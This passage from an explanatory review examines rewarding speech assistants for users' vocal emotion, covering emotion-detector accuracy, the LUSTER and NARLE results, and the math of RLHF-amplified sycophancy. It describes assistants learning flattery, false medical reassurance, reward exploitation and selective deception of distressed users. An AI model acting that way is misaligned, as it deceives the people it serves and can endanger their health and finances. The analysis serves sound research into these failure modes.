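5. A classifier labels the remaining text as positive, neutral or negative, which gives a reward R of +1, 0 or −1. Here R is −1.
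6. The training algorithm, called REINFORCE, adjusts the language model in the direction R·∇ln π(a | s). Here s is the filtered email, a is the chosen intent and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave it. The gradient ∇ points toward making that choice more likely, so a negative reward makes "cancel" less likely for emails like this one.

One such step, with a step size of 1, applied directly to the three scores from which the model computes its probabilities, would lower the probability of "cancel" from 0.30 to 0.12 and raise that of "change" from 0.50 to 0.68. Real steps are much smaller, and training spreads them over many emails. If the filter had kept the congratulations, the classifier might have labelled the reply as positive, and the same algorithm would then have made wrongful cancellations more common.

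The classifier also helps with this. Zhou and colleagues built its training data by inserting emotional remarks at random points in customers' emails. They labelled remarks about the assistant's actions as positive or negative, and general expressions of emotion as neutral. The classifier they chose was 95.4% accurate with the filter and 94.5% accurate without it, so it could separate most of the inserted remarks without the filter's help. Real annoyance may be harder to recognise than the inserted remarks.

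Even when this method works, it identifies only what an emotion is about, not whether the assistant did anything wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly reports that Sam has no time on Friday, and the tenant writes, "This is so frustrating." Her sentence is about the meeting, so the filter keeps it and the assistant loses a point for a correct answer.

Speech makes the problem harder. The tenant's email discusses the baby and the meeting in separate sentences, but her tone of voice can affect everything she says. If she answers only "Oh. Okay.", a filter can't separate her reactions by sentence.

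*NARLE* reports improvements of "up to 43%" over models already trained on a limited set of labelled emails. The starting accuracy on the three-intent task was about 63%. If the 43% comes from that task, it must be a relative gain, because adding 43 percentage points would put accuracy above 100%.

The researchers compared three assumptions about users' reactions. In the first, every user reacted. In the second, 15% did, and the assistant ended up about as accurate after enough training. In the third, 15% reacted but a third of the reactions were wrong, and the assistant learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. On a second task with six possible actions, assistants trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy under either of the first two assumptions and nearly 10 points less under the third.

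These results show that the algorithm can learn from a few noisy reactions, but they reveal less about real emotions. To make a third of the reactions wrong, the researchers had to know which reaction was right, so emotion in these runs seems to have stood for whether the assistant had classified the email correctly. A user who was happy with a wrong answer would have appeared only as random noise. The assistant also couldn't learn to improve users' reactions with pleasant words, because the training changed only its choice of intent.

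### Rewarding emotion with and without the task

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* presents LUSTER, a newer text assistant that uses a language model to write its own replies as it looks up information and makes bookings for a simulated user. The researchers trained LUSTER with an emotion reward, a task reward, both, or neither, so readers can see the effect of each reward.

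With m for the +1, 0 or −1 score of the simulated user's next emotion, the emotion reward for each of several alternative replies is

(m − mean of m) / standard deviation of m.

If four replies get scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four get the same score, training discards them because they offer no comparison. The combined version adds a second term, ρ·A, where A estimates how much a reply improves the chance of completing the task and ρ is the weight given to A.

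The researchers tested this on two language models, Llama and Phi, with 3,000 simulated dialogues for each version. In the table below, sentiment runs from −1 to 1. The error rate covers details the assistant wrongly left out or made up.

| Reward used in training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Llama: errors | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment | Phi: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
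| Neither | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Task only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

With Llama, the emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated users and the lowest rate of completed tasks. The error rate rose by nearly half. The researchers suggest that a reply may please the simulated user even when its information is incomplete or made up.

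With Phi, the emotion reward alone increased the number of completed tasks, so it does not always interfere with task completion. But in both models, it produced the highest sentiment and the highest error rate of the four versions. Phi's error rate was almost as high when the researchers used both rewards.

Both models completed the most tasks when the task reward was added to the emotion reward, but they lost much of the gain in sentiment, which fell from 0.404 to 0.352 with Llama. Some of what had pleased the simulated users therefore seems to have conflicted with helping them, or at least been unnecessary for it.

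This is direct evidence that rewarding a system for users' emotions can make its answers less accurate, but the evidence comes from a simulator, which predicts emotions from a written conversation. A real user may also react later, for instance when she arrives at a restaurant and finds that it has no table for her.

### What recent speech models learn from

LUSTER and *RLVER*, which also rewards a simulated user's emotion, base their rewards on what happens after the assistant's reply. Three speech-model projects from 2025 and 2026 reward qualities of the assistant's own speech.

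In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an automatic judge that takes audio of a user's message and an assistant's reply and scores the reply from 1 to 5. Their dataset contains 30,000 such exchanges, written by GPT-4 and voiced by speech synthesisers. A reply scores 1 if the content is wrong, 3 if the content is good but the voice is unsuitable, and 5 if both are good. Five human experts checked and adjusted the results. In a quarter of the data, the assistant has to infer the right tone without instructions, such as a slow, gentle voice for someone who is crying because her boss criticised her.

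This reward combines emotion matching with a score for content. On 120 recorded conversations between people and real speech assistants, the judge gave the correct score 80.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. It was less accurate, at 74.3%, on the synthetic exchanges where it had to infer the right tone. The project used reinforcement learning to train the judge, which developers could then use to train an assistant.

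The content score might not catch a false reassurance. Ji and colleagues created bad replies by asking GPT-4 for text that was both irrelevant and incorrect. A judge trained on such examples can learn to reject an answer about football when the tenant asks about her lease. But "Yes, a text is fine, you can relax" is relevant, fluent and suitably gentle, so to reject it the judge would have to identify it as false or doubtful.

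*SDiaReward* (2026) focuses on whether a conversation sounds natural. It uses roughly 13,000 pairs to train a reward model to tell real human speech from synthetic versions, and conversational wording from formal written language. The first comparison includes emotion, because synthetic speech often loses it, but the reward is for sounding human, regardless of how the speech affects the listener.

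*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* combines several rewards. Its emotion reward favours the candidate reply closest in emotion to a human recording. The researchers pair the closest candidate with the most distant one and keep the pair only if the two differ by more than a threshold. They train the assistant with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one and needs no separate reward model.

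About 13% of the training pairs (21,600 of 165,700) concern emotion. The rest concern the meaning of the reply (51,100), audio quality (32,000) and intelligibility (61,000). Training on a single reward mainly improved the quality it measured. Training on the rewards together improved both meaning and the naturalness of the audio, but the paper's abstract does not include a similar gain for emotion from combined training.

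None of these three projects uses the user's next utterance as a reward, and their data would have to change before they could. Each exchange in the *WavReward* dataset, for example, ends when the assistant stops speaking, so it contains no user reaction to score.

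## How well does a user's tone of voice show that an answer was good?

A pleased voice is weak evidence that an answer was good, though an annoyed one can be useful evidence that something has just gone wrong. A developer who treats the user's tone as a grade for the last reply has to assume that the detector identified the emotion correctly, that the user feels what her voice expresses, that the reply caused the feeling, and that a reply which pleases her now will also benefit her later. Researchers have measured detectors' accuracy in detail and argued about whether people feel what their voices express, but they have much less evidence about the last two assumptions.

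### Identifying the emotion in a voice

Researchers can't check what the speaker in a recording truly felt, so they usually ask several people to listen and treat the majority label or average rating as correct, or they ask an actor to perform a given emotion and use that as the label. A detector's accuracy is how closely it agrees with those labels.

Tone-of-voice detectors work best on actors. *MAJIC* (2026) reports that an existing detector's accuracy fell from about 85% on professional actors to 65% on people with no acting training. The accuracy of a second method, which also analysed the words, fell from 88% to 44%. Untrained speakers exaggerate less, so their voices give fainter and less consistent cues.

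Many of the high scores for acted speech are also inflated. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published designs twice, first with the same speakers in the training and test data and then with new speakers in the test. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the speakers were new. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a dataset of only four speakers, where guessing would give 14%. That model had mostly learned to recognise the actors. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a speech assistant, because most of its users will not be in its detector's training data.

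*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a good public test for spontaneous speech, in which teams had to label the emotion in podcast clips. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports a top-three result with a macro-F1 just above 0.41. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over all eight emotions, so a detector can't do well by recognising only the common ones. Human listeners had failed to agree on the emotion in about 19% of the training clips, and the organisers left such clips out of the test, which presumably made it easier.

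A reward would more likely use the valence scale than eight labels. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, won the part of the challenge that used scales. The organisers scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²],

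where x is the detector's rating and y is the listeners' average. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no relationship gives 0. The last term lowers the score of a detector whose ratings run too high or too low overall. The winning system reached 0.68 for arousal and 0.64 for valence, which is far from useless.

General-purpose audio models can do worse. On real speech from YouTube, *EmoS* (2026) reports an accuracy of 36.0% for GPT-4o-Audio and 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project's own model got 62.9%, down from 83.8% on synthetic speech. General-purpose models may do poorly partly because they barely detect prosody. In *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, Qwen2.5-Omni, classified the pitch of an utterance correctly 26% of the time, and 75% of the time after training on prosody. But that training alone raised its accuracy on emotions only from 50.8% to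 52.6%.

### Short replies

Most of these tests use longer utterances than people say to a machine. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied real follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company that provides such calls. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard dataset of acted speech.

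Michael and colleagues asked five audio models whether the speaker was frustrated in each turn. On a sample from six calls, the best model scored 71.3% from the audio, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 79.4% on acted clips of similar length. They also tested the models on one-word turns from 30 calls, 39 of which were frustrated. From the transcript alone, each model detected three or four of the 39. Given the audio and an instruction to attend to delivery, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 23, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns that were not frustrated. Without that instruction, it detected four. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, detected four even with the instruction, so a developer who upgrades the detector may change the reward without noticing.

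People did not find short turns much harder to judge than long ones. All three annotators agreed on 75% of one-word turns and 79% of turns with eleven words or more, although they could listen to the surrounding conversation. A person who heard the whole call could probably tell from the tenant's two-word "Oh. Okay." that she was disappointed, but a detector that scored the turn alone might well miss it.

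### Whose emotions the detector gets wrong

In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained emotion detectors on English and Taiwanese Mandarin recordings. A detector trained on 100 hours of Mandarin reached a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.55 for arousal on Mandarin speech, but only 0.27 for valence. An English detector matched these scores after further training on about two hours of Mandarin for arousal and 20 hours for valence.

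The detectors measured arousal better than valence in both English and Mandarin. This is a problem for a reward based on pleasure, which depends mainly on valence. A reward for calm could rely more on arousal, but low arousal doesn't distinguish contentment from disappointment, so the tenant's flat "Oh. Okay." might earn a good score.

Age matters too. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review in which only five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites evidence that emotion detectors work better on women's voices, and that speech systems in general make more errors with children, elderly people and people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes it hard to speak clearly. Autistic people may face a similar problem, since their intonation often differs from other people's, but none of these results measures the size of that problem.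 If a detector classifies an autistic user's ordinary voice as bored, a reply that she found helpful could receive a lower reward.

### Whether the voice shows what the user feels

Even a detector that always agreed with human listeners would measure only expressed emotion. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) describes a 2019 review of the evidence on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They concluded that software detects facial movements well, but that people show the same feeling in many ways and the same expression can come from many feelings. Ong thinks this is probably true of the voice as well. People also adjust their expressions on purpose, to follow social norms, do their jobs or negotiate.

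Cowen, the founder of Hume, is more optimistic. He and the psychologist Dacher Keltner developed semantic space theory, which he sets out in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*. A semantic space is a map of emotions, and the theory concerns how many distinct kinds the map contains, whether they have sharp borders or blend into one another, and which concepts describe them best. Older research often began with six basic emotions, or with valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner instead estimate the map from very large numbers of judgements.

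Listeners in the United States and India heard 2,519 speech recordings with identical wording and recognised at least 12 kinds of emotion in common. This is good evidence that prosody conveys more than pleasantness and excitement in both cultures. However, the study measured what listeners recognised, so it provides little evidence about whether the speakers felt those emotions.

Cowen's evidence about feelings comes from faces. In one study, researchers recorded 45,231 reactions from people who watched 2,185 short videos and reported what they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings. Many movements went with similar experiences in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity, so a detector with one fixed scale could rate equally happy people differently.

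The two sides partly agree. Cowen writes that everyone in the field already accepts that expressions are partly consistent and partly variable. He notes that musicians playing sentimental passages can look as if they are in pain. Hume AI warns developers in its *Use case guidelines* to "never assume a one-to-one mapping between emotional experience and expression".

Researchers still dispute how well expressions predict feelings, and how accurate the predictions must be depends on their use. Barrett's objection is strongest against decisions about one person, such as rejecting a job applicant because she looked anxious. For training, it is enough that people who sound pleased after a reply usually feel better than people who don't, provided the exceptions are unrelated to the reply. Cowen's study makes this plausible for faces. To test it for speech assistants, researchers would have to record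 users' voices after each reply and ask them how they felt.

Semantic space theory is also an argument against the simplest rewards. Hume's guidelines quote Cowen's finding that valence and arousal together capture at most 30% of the variation in the emotional experiences people reliably report. If that is right, a developer who reduces a user's voice to one pleasantness score loses most of the information about the user's emotions.

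### What caused the feeling

The tenant may thank the assistant warmly for a useless answer because she thanks everyone, in which case her warmth has little to do with the answer.

If an answer annoys a user and she says "Oh, brilliant" sarcastically, a detector that relies on her words will score her annoyance as pleasure. Developers have a good reason to include the words, since doing so raised Lertpetchpun and colleagues' valence score from 0.70 to 0.73 on their validation data. But *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) finds that mismatches between words and voice are associated with more errors in spontaneous speech, even when the model receives the audio. With a mismatch, errors became more likely for happy speech in particular, and less likely for fear, anger and sadness.

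Tiredness is easier to handle. A developer can subtract the user's score before the reply from her score after it, much as Ferreira and Lefèvre did with their simulated tourists. If she sounded equally tired both times, the difference is zero. Subtraction doesn't help if her landlord texts her bad news while the assistant is talking, and *NARLE*'s filter for unrelated remarks can't correct for news she never mentions.

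Tone of voice also doesn't show whether an answer was good when the user dislikes talking to an automated agent at all. Michael and colleagues found calls likely to contain frustration partly by searching for patients who had said they did not want to speak to an automated clinician. Such a patient may sound more annoyed with each turn, whatever the agent says.

### Whether a pleasing answer is a good one

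Suppose a man who recently had eye surgery tells his assistant that a dark curtain has spread across part of his vision. The assistant correctly replies that his retina may have detached and that he should go to hospital immediately. He sounds frightened. Another version of the assistant tells him that odd shadows are normal after surgery and will clear up, and he sounds relieved.

The first three assumptions can all hold here. The detector identifies relief, the man is relieved, and the reply is the reason. The reward still favours the answer that may leave him blind, and a more accurate detector would only reward that mistake more reliably.

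In most conversations, a helpful answer also pleases the user. Someone who asks for a bus time and gets the right one is usually satisfied. A developer who compared users' tone with answer quality over a million ordinary requests might therefore be reassured by a positive correlation, even if it reversed in the small share of cases where the honest answer was unwelcome.

To find those cases, the developer needs to know what happened later. Ong argues that whoever deploys an emotion-reading system should keep checking whether its outcomes match the intended ones, and warns that operators will be tempted to trust the system because checking is expensive. For the eye patient, the developer would have to check whether he was treated in time, which can't be determined from his voice a second after the reply.

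### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some of these problems harm training more than others. Random errors are as likely to help one reply as another, and they shrink when scores are averaged. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n users has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The errors caused by landlords' texts and coughs are mostly random. This is also why Ferreira and Lefèvre's system could tolerate randomly reversed signals.

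When errors in tone scores systematically favour one kind of reply, collecting more data makes training favour that reply more reliably, even if it is the worse one. Suppose that on a scale from −1 to 1, tenants who hear the truth about their leases score −0.2 on average and tenants who get false reassurance score 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the developer tries each reply on four tenants, the honest one will have the higher average about one time in eight, by luck. If she tries each on 100 tenants, it will practically never have the higher average.

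A detector's bias against certain users doesn't always distort comparisons between replies. If it scores every older user 0.2 too low, the error cancels when the developer compares two replies that were both given to older users. But if the assistant tends to give older users different replies, those replies will look worse than they are when compared with replies given to younger users.

More human labels won't necessarily remove such biases. Ong points out that extra raters average out individual quirks but can entrench a prejudice that the raters share. He cites a test in which two commercial face-reading systems rated African American sportsmen as showing more negative emotion than white sportsmen, even after the researchers adjusted for how broadly each man smiled.

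An assistant can also learn to exploit systematic errors that have nothing to do with users' feelings. Cowen admits that the face-reading network he helped build at Google labelled anyone in sunglasses as proud. An assistant rewarded for users' pride, as measured by that network, could increase its reward by telling people to put on sunglasses.

When the models read transcripts of the patient calls, they labelled short turns calm far too often. In the 24 calls with a natural mix of moods, 6.7% of one-word turns were frustrated, but four of the five models flagged at most 0.7% of them. If a developer used such a detector to penalise frustration, the assistant could learn to raise its score by asking questions that people answer with "yes" or "no", even if its patients were as frustrated as before.

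### Ratings and clicks are weak evidence too

A defender of tone could reply that other signals of a good answer are flawed too. Few users leave ratings, those who do are unusual, and the eye patient would probably give the false reassurance a thumbs-up. A user who copies an answer may be copying a mistake.

A rating given on the spot predicts later benefit no better than tone of voice does. But ratings avoid many of tone's other problems, because the developer doesn't need a detector to read a thumbs-up and the user normally means it as a judgement of the reply. Tone's main advantage is still that it is available for more replies than ratings are.

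Tone adds the most information to a transcript when the user can see that the assistant has failed. Suppose she asks for an alarm at 6:15 and the assistant sets it for 6:50. She corrects it, it makes the same mistake again, and she says "Fine" in a clipped voice. The transcript looks like acceptance, but her voice suggests she has given up. She knows what she asked for, the failure has only just happened, and fixing it would help her, so her annoyance is a fairly good guide to the quality of the reply.

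In the patient calls, one patient answered "No" twice within minutes, frustrated only one of those times, and the models that used transcripts missed the difference. Across the 30 calls, Michael and colleagues counted the turns that both Gemini 2.5 models confidently judged not to be frustrated. There were 578 such turns when the models used transcripts, and 13.0% of them were in fact frustrated. With audio there were 333, of which 6.9% were frustrated. Part of this improvement came from the models confidently ruling out frustration less often with audio.

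How useful a frustration flag is depends on what the developer does with it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a one-word turn as frustrated, it was wrong roughly three times in four, even though the sample contained more frustration than ordinary calls do. If a flag only makes the assistant ask "Did I get the time right?", a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. If each flag lowers the reward for the previous reply, most penalties will fall on replies that didn't frustrate the user.

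## Why would a reward for pleasure or calm favour flattery?

Rewarding an assistant when its user sounds pleased favours flattery if users sound happier after a flattering answer than after an honest one, unless a reward for accuracy outweighs the difference. Rewarding it when the user sounds calm favours false reassurance for the same reason. Both problems can arise even if the detector works correctly and the developer wants an honest assistant.

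### An invented example

Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether she should borrow £60,000 against her house to open an ice-cream shop. Her plan relies on selling as much in January as in July. The assistant could answer bluntly: "No. Your sales figures are unrealistic, and you could lose the house." It could say the same thing kindly: "You've clearly worked hard on this, but the plan needs summer sales all year, so I wouldn't risk the house on it. Could you try a market stall first?" Or it could flatter her: "What a wonderful idea! People will love it. Go for it."

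The table gives each reply a score q for the quality of its advice, from 0 to 1, and a vocal valence v for how pleased she sounds afterwards, from −1 to 1. All the numbers are invented. The reward is w·v + (1 − w)·q, where w is the weight the developer gives to her tone.

| Reply | Quality q | Valence v | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt honesty | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
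| Kind honesty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Flattery overtakes blunt honesty once w exceeds about 0.44, and kind honesty once w exceeds about 0.58. In general, it beats an honest reply when

w > Δq / (Δq + Δv),

where Δq is how much better the honest advice is and Δv is how much happier the flattery makes her sound. Kind wording makes Δv smaller, so an assistant with good manners can tolerate a heavier weight on tone. But kindness can't remove the whole difference if the woman was hoping to hear yes.

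If she finds the flattery insincere and sounds no happier after it, flattery has no advantage at any weight. The argument therefore depends on how people sound after flattery and after unwelcome advice, which none of the studies described so far measured.

The weight at which flattery beats kind honesty also depends on who scores the quality. An automatic judge with little information about ice-cream shops may give the flattering reply a quality score of 0.8 instead of 0.2, which would lower that weight from 0.58 to about 0.17.

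### How training amplifies the advantage

Suppose the developer rewards tone alone. The assistant starts out giving the three replies equally often. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(5v), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The multipliers are about 0.4 for blunt honesty, 2.7 for kind honesty and 33 for flattery. After training, the assistant flatters her about 91% of the time.

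The exponential comes from the standard way of training a policy to earn more reward without moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of such training as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp(β·r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of training, which is 5 in this example. Real training only approximates this result.

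Flattery takes longer to become common in an assistant that begins with better habits. If the assistant flatters her 5% of the time at first and is kind and honest 55% of the time, the same training raises flattery to about 50%. Doubling β raises it to 93%. But if it flatters her in only one of every 10,000 replies at first, training with β = 5 raises that to about one in 540.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for this. Let g be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other. Training changes the share of flattering replies by

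Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β·r) and the covariance is taken over the replies the starting policy would give. If flattery tends to go with high values of exp(β·r), it becomes more common. When training is light, it is enough to compare averages, so flattery increases if flattering replies earn more on average than the others.

Strong training can reverse that comparison because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose nine in ten flattering replies sound insincere and score 0, while the tenth is convincing and scores 1. Flattery then averages 0.1, compared with 0.2 for kind honesty, so light training makes flattery rarer. With β = 5, however, the average multiplier is 15.7 for flattery and 2.7 for kind honesty. Flattery becomes more common, and nearly all of it is the convincing kind. A developer who saw flattery decline after a little training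 could be wrong to conclude that more training was safe.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for this pattern in text models, using questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A reward can therefore make an assistant more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on others, which an average over all questions would hide.

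Those reward models were trained on people's choices between replies, not on anyone's voice. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because she may share the mistake that the answer should correct. A reward for the user's tone always makes the user the judge, so the woman who wrote the business plan also grades the advice about it.

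Training may also miss replies that are both honest and kind. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an assistant that places honesty and agreement at opposite ends of a single scale. If agreement earns approval more often than honesty does, the assistant concludes that agreeing is the better choice. It can't represent a reply that disagrees and is still welcome. Language models can learn more complicated patterns, but training can favour a kind, honest reply only if one appears among the candidates.

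### Why the quality score is usually missing

The formula w·v + (1 − w)·q assumes the developer knows both v and q. In live use, the microphone supplies a new v almost every time the user speaks, but q may take years to discover. The ice-cream shop might fail after fourteen months, or a hot summer might save a bad plan, and the assistant may never receive that information.

This difference is part of the appeal of emotion as a reward. Shi and Yu favoured it for their bus-information service because a trained detector needs no further hand labelling and because sentiment doesn't depend on what the user is trying to do. So developers could use the same reward for another task without knowing anything about it. But a score that requires no knowledge of the task can't distinguish good advice from bad. The bus service had a separate score for success, which was easy to calculate because each simulated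 caller had a fixed destination.

Suppose the developer learns q in only a fraction f of conversations and counts it as zero in the others. On average, the reward becomes

w·v + (1 − w)·f·q.

With w = 0.3, kind honesty earns a much higher reward than flattery if the developer learns q in every conversation. Flattery earns more if she learns q in fewer than about 31% of conversations. At 10%, flattery earns about 0.22 and kind honesty 0.12, even though w is still 0.3.

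She could average q only over conversations where she knows it, or use a judge to estimate the missing scores. The average would restore the intended weight, but it would mainly reflect questions with quick, checkable answers. The judge would cover every question, but it would bring back the problem of the 0.8 for a bad business plan.

### When the target is calm

Rewarding calm favours different mistakes from rewarding pleasure. Suppose a 58-year-old man tells his assistant that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs and that his left arm aches. The assistant should tell him to call an ambulance immediately. If it does, the arousal in his voice might reach 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tells him that it is probably nothing and he should lie down, his arousal might fall to 0.3. A developer who subtracts arousal from the reward would give the warning −0.8 and the reassurance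 a higher reward, −0.3.

Kind wording helps less here than it did with the loan, because the woman can reject the loan without feeling agitated, but the man has to get up and phone for help. If he sounds as relaxed after the warning as before it, he may not have understood how serious his situation is. Once the ambulance is on its way, keeping him calm is useful. A reward for calm is the same before and after the call, so the developer would need another way to separate the two situations.

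The same reward could also favour replies that avoid the subject. With the business plan, "There's no hurry, see how you feel after Christmas" might earn more than "What a wonderful idea!", because a delighted person often sounds excited rather than calm. Putting off the decision does her little harm unless she has already signed the loan agreement and has only until tomorrow to cancel it.

Calm is sometimes a better target than pleasure. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models to serve users' well-being, describes a reported case in which a user's speculative late-night chat with an assistant became an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency. Over several days, the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated. If the user had been speaking aloud, a reward for pleasure might have encouraged the assistant to continue, whereas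 a reward for calm could have penalised it for the user's rising excitement.

Rewarding pleasure and calm together doesn't solve the problem, because relief is both. The assistant could score highly on both by telling the man that his chest pain is probably nothing. *Position* argues that ordinary text training overemphasises "immediate affect repair", or making the user feel better at once. It argues that models do this by agreeing with users, accepting their framing and helping them save face, even when discomfort or disagreement would be better for their well-being.

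### What a voice adds

Text assistants can flatter people too, but a speech assistant can also change how it sounds. People often answer a warm voice warmly, so the assistant may be able to raise v by sounding warmer, without changing the wording of its advice. The emotion training in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* targeted only delivery, but the experiment did not measure how a listener's voice changed in response.

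A warmer voice reduces the incentive to flatter only if it raises the woman's valence more after an honest reply than after a flattering one. If it adds 0.3 whatever the assistant tells her, flattery still leads kind honesty by 0.5. If it adds 0.4 to the honest reply but only 0.1 to the flattering one, the difference shrinks to 0.2, and flattery earns the higher reward only when w exceeds about 0.78. A warm voice might instead make the flattery more believable and widen the difference.

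The assistant's own tone of voice also makes the emotion score harder to interpret. If users sound happier after an update, the assistant may have given better answers, or the same answers in a nicer voice.

Even training that doesn't change the assistant's words can produce false reassurance, because tone is part of a warning. "You should call an ambulance" sounds less urgent in a light, unhurried voice. A reward for calm could teach the assistant to use that voice.

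Emotion detection also lets the policy identify distressed users. *Sympatheia*'s training data include questions in a neutral voice, each paired with several replies for users in different emotional states, so the model learns to change what it says and how it says it to suit the user's emotional state, even when the user's words are the same. This can be considerate, since a frightened person and a curious one may need different answers to a question about chest pain. But an assistant rewarded for how the user sounds next could use the same information to decide whom to reassure.

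Suppose 20% of users are distressed. Composed users sound better after an honest answer (a reward of 0.4) than after false reassurance (0.1), while distressed users sound much worse after honesty (−0.4) than after reassurance (0.7). A policy that can't tell the groups apart gets a slightly higher average reward from honesty (0.24) than from reassurance (0.22). A policy that can detect distress averages 0.46 by telling composed users the truth and giving distressed users false reassurance.

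Calm testers would find this assistant honest, and so would most of its users. It would give false answers only to the people least able to cope with the consequences. Experimenters have already produced this kind of targeting in text models trained on simulated users' approval.

### A mood reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Training can use mood without making flattery the best policy. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a system toward its goal. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, earning more reward during the part of each lap that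 headed toward the goal.

An assistant could do something similar if a developer rewarded every improvement in mood and ignored every decline. Suppose it worries and then reassures the woman twice, so that her valence goes from 0 to −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. It earns 1 point for each improvement, or 2 in total. An assistant that raised her valence straight from 0 to 0.5 would earn 0.5.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Let s be the situation before the assistant's action and s′ the situation after it. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation, such as the valence in the user's latest utterance. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that if a developer adds

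γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward at each step, every policy that was best before is still best, and no other policy becomes best. Ferreira and Lefèvre used this form for their simulated tourists.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why it works and where it can fail. When the extra rewards from a conversation of N steps are added up, the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

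γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start).

Φ(start) doesn't affect the choice between replies, because the assistant can't influence how the user felt at the start. But it can influence how she feels at the end of the conversation, so the developer must give Φ a fixed value there, usually zero, whatever her mood.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. The correct one has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the wrong one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the developer doesn't set the final potentials to zero, the wrong ending gives the system more total reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

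To apply this to the business plan, suppose γ = 1, tone and quality have equal weight, and the woman's valence starts at 0. Flattery earns 0.7 when she brightens and loses 0.7 when the conversation ends. Kind honesty gains and then loses 0.2, and blunt honesty loses and then regains 0.2. Each reply's mood rewards add up to zero, so only quality affects the ranking. Both honest replies beat flattery because they score 0.9 for quality and flattery scores 0.2.

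A direct reward for mood does not cancel out in this way, so flattery keeps its 0.7 and totals 0.9, compared with 0.7 for blunt honesty and 1.1 for kind honesty. If her mood stays the same for three turns and the assistant collects the mood reward on each, flattery reaches 2.3 and kind honesty only 1.5. A direct reward can therefore also encourage an assistant to prolong a pleasant conversation. Shi and Yu rewarded sentiment directly, although their penalty for extra turns discouraged this.

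*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every case. A direct mood reward may still be harmless for a particular assistant, but the developer would have to show this from the details of the task.

The theorem holds for any potential, so even a detector that scored everyone in a noisy room as delighted would leave the best policy unchanged. A bad potential could still slow learning, and training that stops early may not reach the best policy. Shaping also doesn't help a developer who wants happier users, because the assistant can't increase its total reward by making them happy. It can only help the assistant learn sooner what the original reward already favours. If the original reward is users' approval, shaping preserves the incentive to seek it, and if there is no original reward, every reply earns the same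 total reward.

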